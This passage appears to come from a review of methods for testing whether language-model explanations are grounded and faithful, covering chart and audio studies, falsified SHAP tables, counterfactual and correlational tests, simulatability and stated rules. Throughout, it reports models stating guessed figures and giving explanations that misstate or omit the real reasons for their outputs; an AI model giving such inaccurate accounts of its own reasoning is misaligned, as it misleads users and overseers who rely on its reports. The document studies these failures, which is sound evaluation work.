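Zhou and colleagues also varied the plot. Removing it while leaving the numbers in the prompt changed most models' scores only slightly, and sometimes improved them. Writing the values on the plot had a much larger effect, raising the accuracy of stated means by 8 to 18 percentage points and of stated minima by 9 to 26 across five models. Testing whether a model can read a curve therefore requires removing the numbers printed inside the image as well as those in the prompt.

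A model that ignores a plot when writing a caption may still be able to use it when asked a direct question. In a separate multiple-choice test, eight models had to find the value at a given position in a short series. Seven did better with only the plot than with only the numbers, and the eighth did equally well with either. GPT-4o, for example, scored 60% with the plot and 47% with the numbers. Five of the eight did worse with both the plot and the numbers than with the plot alone. The test had only 75 questions, so the differences for individual models are uncertain.

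Training can also increase guessing. Before training on the benchmark's captions, LLaVA 1.6 described a productivity index for Malawi without giving its average. After training, it gave an average of 99.88, when the true figure was 98.93. Zhou and colleagues present this as a failure, although 99.88 is within their 5% tolerance. The index is defined as 100 in 2015, so a number near 100 is an easy guess. The same caption gave the country's historical average as 94.84, when the true figure was 61.88. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training captions usually included an average, so the model learned to state one whether or not it could calculate it.

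### Hearing pain and reading about it

Models that take audio may also respond to a speaker's words rather than their voice. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, tested seven audio models on recordings of people holding a hand in ice water or warm water. The speakers read neutral sentences and stated their pain ratings aloud.

The models identified the level of pain with 87.5% to 99.7% accuracy when the speakers stated a rating, but every model was close to chance when the speakers read neutral sentences and only the voice could reveal pain.

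The researchers then added acoustic measurements, such as loudness and pitch, to the prompt as text. In the test below, each model heard the same person read the same sentence twice and chose the recording in which the person was more likely to be in pain. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Audio only | Audio and measurements | Measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.4% | 82.2% | 89.4% |
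| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.9% | 71.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 51.9% | 69.7% | 76.9% |
| gpt-realtime-mini | 48.6% | 66.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.5% | 55.8% | 64.9% |
| gpt-realtime | 50.0% | 53.8% | 67.8% |

All six models did better with the measurements, and better still without the audio. The last column shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't need the audio, but if an evaluator had tested only the middle condition, its 82.2% there would have looked like evidence that it could hear pain. The study scores predictions of pain rather than quoted values, so it shows which source the models could use but not whether they would report a loudness or pitch correctly.

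It also includes clear cases of guessing. In the audio-only test, gpt-realtime chose the second recording in all 208 comparisons, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received 20 labelled examples for single recordings, its share of "pain" answers rose from under 1% to 66%, but it gave that answer about as often for people who were not in pain as for people who were. Tabulating the answers shows these patterns even when overall accuracy looks ordinary.

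A model can also detect a property without using it. Li and colleagues raised and lowered one property of a recording and asked models which version had more of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the higher-pitched version every time and the louder one 96% of the time, but it could not detect pain from the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored only 60% on pitch, although the researchers could partly recover the pitch from its final layers. As with the learned vectors in CoLMbo-SV, the model contained information that was missing from its answers.

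### Falsified SHAP tables

Another test of where a statement comes from is to supply false information and see whether the text repeats it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did this in 2024 with the falsified SHAP tables described earlier, in which only the feature values were correct. Each model wrote four explanations for each of 60 cases. The table compares these explanations with the true SHAP tables.

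| Writer | Quoted values correct | Order of importance correct | Direction of influence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.978–0.993 | 0.012–0.037 | 0.288–0.312 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.979 | 0.054–0.062 | 0.308–0.312 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.976–0.987 | 0.008–0.025 | 0.237–0.267 |
| Mistral Large | 0.980–0.994 | 0.017–0.037 | 0.150–0.175 |

A model that copied the false table perfectly would score 1 for values and 0 for order and direction. The models came close to these scores for values and order, but for direction they restored 15% to 31% of the true signs. With correct tables, they got at most about 4% of the signs wrong.

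An explanation can copy its numbers from the prompt and take its reasons from elsewhere. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that these reasons come from the models' prior knowledge. As a first plausibility check, they looked at which signs the models changed for the data on Portuguese students. The models most often changed the sign for past failures, where the false table could imply that failing more classes helps a student pass. The researchers also note that a feature's true sign depends strongly on whether its value is above or below average, which largely fixed the direction of each correction in advance.

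A model could also have restored some signs to make the reasons fit the prediction. The prompt gave the predicted probability, and flipping every sign made the table disagree with it. For example, if the prediction was that a student would pass, the false table listed mostly reasons to expect a failure. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from prior knowledge.

The same problem arises in a more recent case, where nobody had falsified the table. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) had phi-2, a small language model, explain why a classifier gave a loan applicant a 94% risk of default. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The explanation gave the applicant's age, income and venture as reasons for the high risk, but all three had negative attributions, meaning they lowered it. It never mentioned the size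 of the loan, by far the largest factor. Age was not among the four factors listed in the prompt, so the model had no direction for age to copy.

Pratama and Tseng attribute the errors to the model's prior beliefs, such as that high incomes are good and ventures are speculative. This fits the error about the venture but not the one about income, because a belief that high incomes are good should have led the model to say that income lowered the risk. All three errors would be explained if the model presented every factor as a reason for the high rating. That would also fit Van den Bulck and colleagues' finding that most direction errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for refusal. But this is one audited case with a weak model, and Pratama and Tseng caution that it gives no failure rate.

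Neither study shows how often current models would override a table. The near-perfect direction scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* come from correct SHAP tables, where common sense and the table usually agree. A stricter test would falsify the signs and vary two other parts of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | If the cause is prior knowledge | If the model fits reasons to the prediction |
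|---|---|---|
| Replace the feature names and descriptions with neutral labels such as "feature 7" | Corrections mostly disappear | Corrections continue |
| Change the stated prediction to agree with the false signs | Corrections continue | Corrections mostly disappear |

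## Whether the features mentioned are the ones behind the decision

Suppose two loan-risk models rate the same applicant as high risk, one using only her debt ratio and the other only her missed payments. Both explain the rating by citing "a debt ratio of 0.38", which matches her record. The explanations are equally grounded, but only the first model's gives the real reason for its rating. Since the text and the record are the same, an evaluator can tell the models apart only by experimenting on them.

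### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced the counterfactual test, which has three steps:

1. Insert a word or phrase into the input and run the model again.
2. Keep the cases in which the output changes.
3. Check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted text.

If inserted text changes a model's answer, an explanation that doesn't mention that text leaves out something that affected the decision. Siegel and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. The model was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It first assigned nearly all the probability to the answer that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned a 93.8% probability to the man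 being outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, which was also in the original text.

With tabular data, the evaluator can change a value instead of inserting a word. If raising the debt ratio from 0.38 to 0.60 changes the rating, the new explanation should mention the debt ratio.

The score is the share of output-changing edits that the explanations mention. A low score is evidence of unfaithfulness, but a high score is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that repeats the whole input also scores high. The test also ignores how much an edit shifts the output probabilities. An edit that moves a probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change of output, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

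### Correlating mentions with the size of the effect

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, fixed both problems with a correlational version of the test. They measure each edit's effect by the total shift in the model's probabilities:

- effect = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|, summed over the possible outputs

With two possible outputs, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. The score is the Pearson correlation between the effect and the mention, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the edit and 0 if it doesn't. An equivalent formula shows what the score rewards:

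- correlation = (average effect of mentioned edits − average effect of unmentioned edits) / standard deviation of all effects × √(share mentioned × share unmentioned)

Suppose a language model gives an applicant a 0.40 probability of being high risk, and it rates anyone above 0.50 as high risk. An evaluator adds one sentence at a time to her application and compares two explainers of the result. Explainer 1 mentions everything in the application, and Explainer 2 mentions only some of it.

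| Added sentence | New probability | Effect | Rating changes | Explainer 1 mentions it | Explainer 2 mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lost her job in May | 0.90 | 0.50 | yes | yes | yes |
| She has a second loan | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
| She rents her flat | 0.48 | 0.08 | no | yes | no |
| She banks online | 0.40 | 0.00 | no | yes | no |

Both explainers mention the two sentences that changed the rating, so both get a perfect score on the counterfactual test. On the correlational test, Explainer 2 scores 0.92, because the sentences it mentions have an average effect of 0.40 and the others only 0.04. Explainer 1 mentions every sentence, leaving none to compare them with, so its correlation is undefined and it gets no credit. If it left out one sentence at random, its correlation would be zero on average.

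The same thing happened in the 2024 experiments. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into three sets of questions and had Llama 2 models answer and then explain. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Task | Output-changing insertions left out of the explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
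| Common-sense questions with five options (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The common-sense questions have the best result on the first measure and the worst on the second. The model's explanations for them were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most insertions whether or not these mattered. The prompts contained 20 human-written explanations for the model to imitate, and those for this task were wordy, so the low correlation may reflect the examples as much as the model.

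Both tests look only for the inserted word. They miss synonyms, and an illogical explanation passes as long as it contains the right words.

### Verbosity, rare effects and model size

In their 2025 follow-up, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 language models and found that the correlation has a weakness of its own: it depends on how many of the edits matter. They show this with a simpler version that records only whether the output changed. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false-mention rate and *k* is the number of edits that matter divided by the number that don't, then:

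- correlation = √*k* × (*h* − *f*) / √((*hk* + *f*) × ((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*))

Suppose a thorough explainer mentions 90% of the edits that matter and 30% of the rest, while a concise one mentions 50% and 5%.

| | Half of all edits matter | 1.4% of edits matter |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough explainer | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Concise explainer | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The explainers behave the same way in both columns, but their ranking reverses. When few edits matter, most of an explainer's mentions are false, and the correlation penalises them heavily. The 1.4% is how often a random insertion actually changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on ComVE. Asking that model for concise explanations raised its correlation, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in faithfulness. F-AUROC, the score described earlier that combines several explanation lengths, avoids this problem because it keeps the two rates separate.

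The simpler correlation is still useful because it accounts for 92% of the variation in the original one and doesn't need the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

Within each model family, larger models were more faithful on every measure. Later evidence on size is more mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, faithfulness rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among closed models. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had earlier found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset, so an evaluator can't infer how faithful a system's explanations are from its size.

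Siegel and colleagues also caution that they used common-sense tasks, where the real reason for a correct answer is usually acceptable to people. A lender's model that relied on an applicant's postcode would be a harder case, because the lender might not want to give that reason in a letter to the applicant.

### Making the changes informative

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on changing the input are unreliable for language models. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also answer from general knowledge rather than the input, for example by still predicting a film review's sentiment when the review no longer contains any words that express it.

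An evaluator needs a baseline to address the first two problems. They can run the unchanged application several times, then run it with changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the fields. If the rating changes in 10% of those runs and in 12% of runs after an edit to the debt ratio, the difference doesn't show that the ratio matters.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use repeated runs in this way. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses. The difference is far too large to be ordinary variation, and it supports the explanation that the names misled the model.

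The third problem is partly evidence about the explanation, because a citation is doubtful if the model gives the same answer without the cited words, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a feature was irrelevant. In the housing case described earlier, the family's assets and its home were each enough to bar admission, so changing only one would leave the refusal in place. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant. An evaluator who suspects this should also change features in pairs.

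### The evidence behind CoLMbo-SV's verdicts

In CoLMbo-SV's reports, 82% of the numbers match a measurement. Baali and colleagues examined whether the reports discuss the acoustic properties behind the model's verdicts. They first looked for 20 properties, such as pitch and breathiness, in the speaker embeddings. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to recognise which of two recordings had more of it. The classifier's weights define a direction for the property in the embedding space. They kept the 14 properties that the classifiers recognised well enough.

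They then calculated how strongly the verdict would respond to a tiny step in each direction:

- sensitivity = average size of the verdict's change along the property's direction / average size of its change along the steepest direction

The written verdict was significantly more sensitive to all fourteen properties than to random directions. For each of 600 pairs of recordings, the researchers took the three properties to which the verdict was most sensitive and checked whether the report mentioned them. As a control, they compared each report with the top three properties from a different pair. They also repeated the experiment with prompts that named the influential properties.

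| Prompt | Mentions of this pair's top three | Mentions of another pair's top three | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.3% | 49.6% | 0.027 |
| Names this pair's top three | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.028 |
| Names another pair's top three | 51.7% | 49.2% | 0.024 |

The reports discuss the evidence for their own pair barely more often than the evidence for another pair. Naming the influential properties in the prompt made no difference, and 79% of the reports listed exactly the same features as before. Baali and colleagues conclude that CoLMbo-SV repeats a template learned from its training reports. The language model that wrote those training reports was given the measurements and the correct verdict but no information about what drives CoLMbo-SV's decisions, so CoLMbo-SV had no examples to learn this from.

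The 600 pairs had 118 different sets of top-three properties, and the most common set covered only 10% of the pairs, so the low lift isn't due to a lack of variety.

A less demanding measure, the share of discussed features to which the verdict is sensitive, would have hidden the problem. That share is 83.5%, but choosing features at random would give 81.2%, because the verdict is sensitive to 13 of the 16 features that a report can discuss.

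The trained Qwen2-Audio had a higher lift, 0.092. However, the researchers compared its reports with the properties that influence CoLMbo-SV's verdict, not Qwen2-Audio's, so this isn't evidence that it explains its decisions better.

CoLMbo-SV also outputs a numerical score for whether the speakers match. That score was sensitive to only two of the properties, both of which describe how much the pitch varies. A report could therefore explain the written verdict perfectly and still be wrong about the score, so anyone testing such a system has to specify which output the explanation is for.

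The analysis estimates how sensitive the verdict is to a very small change in the embedding, but nobody made a voice breathier and ran the system again. The estimate can be misleading when a decision is already certain, because a small change in a property may hardly affect the verdict even if a large change would reverse it. The directions may also mix several properties. Baali and colleagues note that the pitch direction may partly represent the speaker's sex. The measure also ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether a property counted for or against a match. A stronger test would alter one property of a recording, as Huo and colleagues did with loudness, and check both the verdict and the report.

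### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Someone who knows a model's real reasons should be able to predict its answers in similar cases. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. It covers the whole content of an explanation, including the direction of each influence and any exceptions, while the tests above count only mentions of features.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured it for 18 language models, mostly with tabular data such as medical and employee records. Five other models saw each model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a second, with and without the explanation. The second case came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

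- normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. It varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them.

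Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the model's answers, which no explanation could predict. But for Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a gain of 78%, and the measured gain was 36%.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They interpret the difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the figures also imply that around nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that an outside model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease. An evaluator checking whether an explanation describes the particular model that gave it needs the same control.

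Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. The reasoning of Llama 3 8B raised a predictor's accuracy by 24 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by about 18 points for those of two other models. The study also compared types of explanation:

| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in accuracy (percentage points, three models) |
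|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Fixed template that quotes the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution results reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Fixed template that quotes the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewording the attribution results made them more fluent but much less useful than quoting the sentence. Some of the large gain for step-by-step reasoning may come from leaked answers, because the second question was a different one about the same passage, and in one printed example the reasoning reads like a direct answer to it.

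Explanations written after the answer did much better in an earlier study. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions and found almost no difference between these explanations and reasoning written before the answer. Reasoning raised a weaker judge model's accuracy at predicting answers by 30 percentage points on average, and later explanations raised it by 32. Both gains were about 15 points for a stronger judge, because it could already predict more of the answers without help. Human participants also predicted better with explanations. The size of the gain therefore depends on the reader and on how the evaluator changes the questions, so both need to stay fixed when comparing systems.

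Longer outputs are harder to predict. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into separate points and checked how many held for a new input. The points held fairly reliably for news summaries but not for medical suggestions. In one illustration, an explanation for a patient with a long-lasting blocked nose recommended an endoscopy, a test for infection and a saline wash. When another patient described the same symptoms, the model suggested an antihistamine, a saline spray and a humidifier, so only saline appeared in both.

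Access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily help. Karvonen and colleagues asked predictors whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use three tools that read the model's activations, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. CoLMbo-SV's reports similarly describe relevant material without identifying its effect.

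### Stated rules and actual predictions

Some explanations contain a rule for all cases, such as "applicants with debt ratios above 0.40 are high risk". An evaluator can apply the rule to every case and compare the results with the model's predictions.

In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki did something similar in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February of that year. They built 20 artificial datasets with two numeric features and two-dimensional patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. They gave the model 60 labelled points, had it predict the labels of 400 others and state the rule it had used, and then drew the boundary that the rule implied.

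| | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Predictions and stated rule both match the true pattern | 6 |
| Predictions match, stated rule doesn't | 4 |
| Neither matches | 10 |

The four datasets in the middle row are the clearest evidence of a gap between the model's stated rule and its predictions, because following that rule would have made the predictions worse. The ten datasets in the last row are harder to interpret. The researchers compared both the rule and the predictions with the true pattern, so the model may have faithfully described a wrong rule or described a rule it didn't use. They also judged the matches by eye.

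The model may have made its predictions by something like nearest-neighbour matching, since a simple method that gives each new point the label of its nearest known neighbour agreed with the model on 91% of points. If so, the model had no general rule to report, and any rule it stated would have been a summary made up afterwards.

Measuring agreement between the rule and the predictions directly, with a correction for chance such as Cohen's kappa, would settle the ambiguous cases.

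### The case for partial and after-the-fact explanations

As Baali and colleagues argue, an explanation can be useful without reconstructing the entire computation. A speaker-recognition system may use information that nobody has named or can measure, and restricting it to named properties could make it less accurate. They therefore accept a partial explanation as long as what it does explain is faithful, but their own reports do not meet that standard.

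An explanation written after the decision can still be accurate, even though it can't have helped to produce that decision. Siegel and colleagues distinguish between reasoning that helped to produce an answer and reasoning that correctly describes how the model reached it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess. In medicine, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's record, and it matters much less whether the evidence influenced the model. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different uses. A doctor who reads the model's text as a summary of the record needs it to be grounded and complete, while a loan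 applicant who plans to pay off debt before reapplying needs to know what caused the refusal.

Checking facts about the input is valuable in both situations because it takes little work, requires no access to the model, and can expose errors that matter whatever the model's reasons were. If a letter says that an applicant missed three payments and she missed one, she can dispute it immediately. The letter may still describe the decision faithfully, because the model could have misread the record and refused her for that reason. In that case, the check has revealed a fault in the decision as well as in the letter. The lender can test this by correcting the number in the prompt, or stating it more clearly, and seeing whether the model still refuses the loan.
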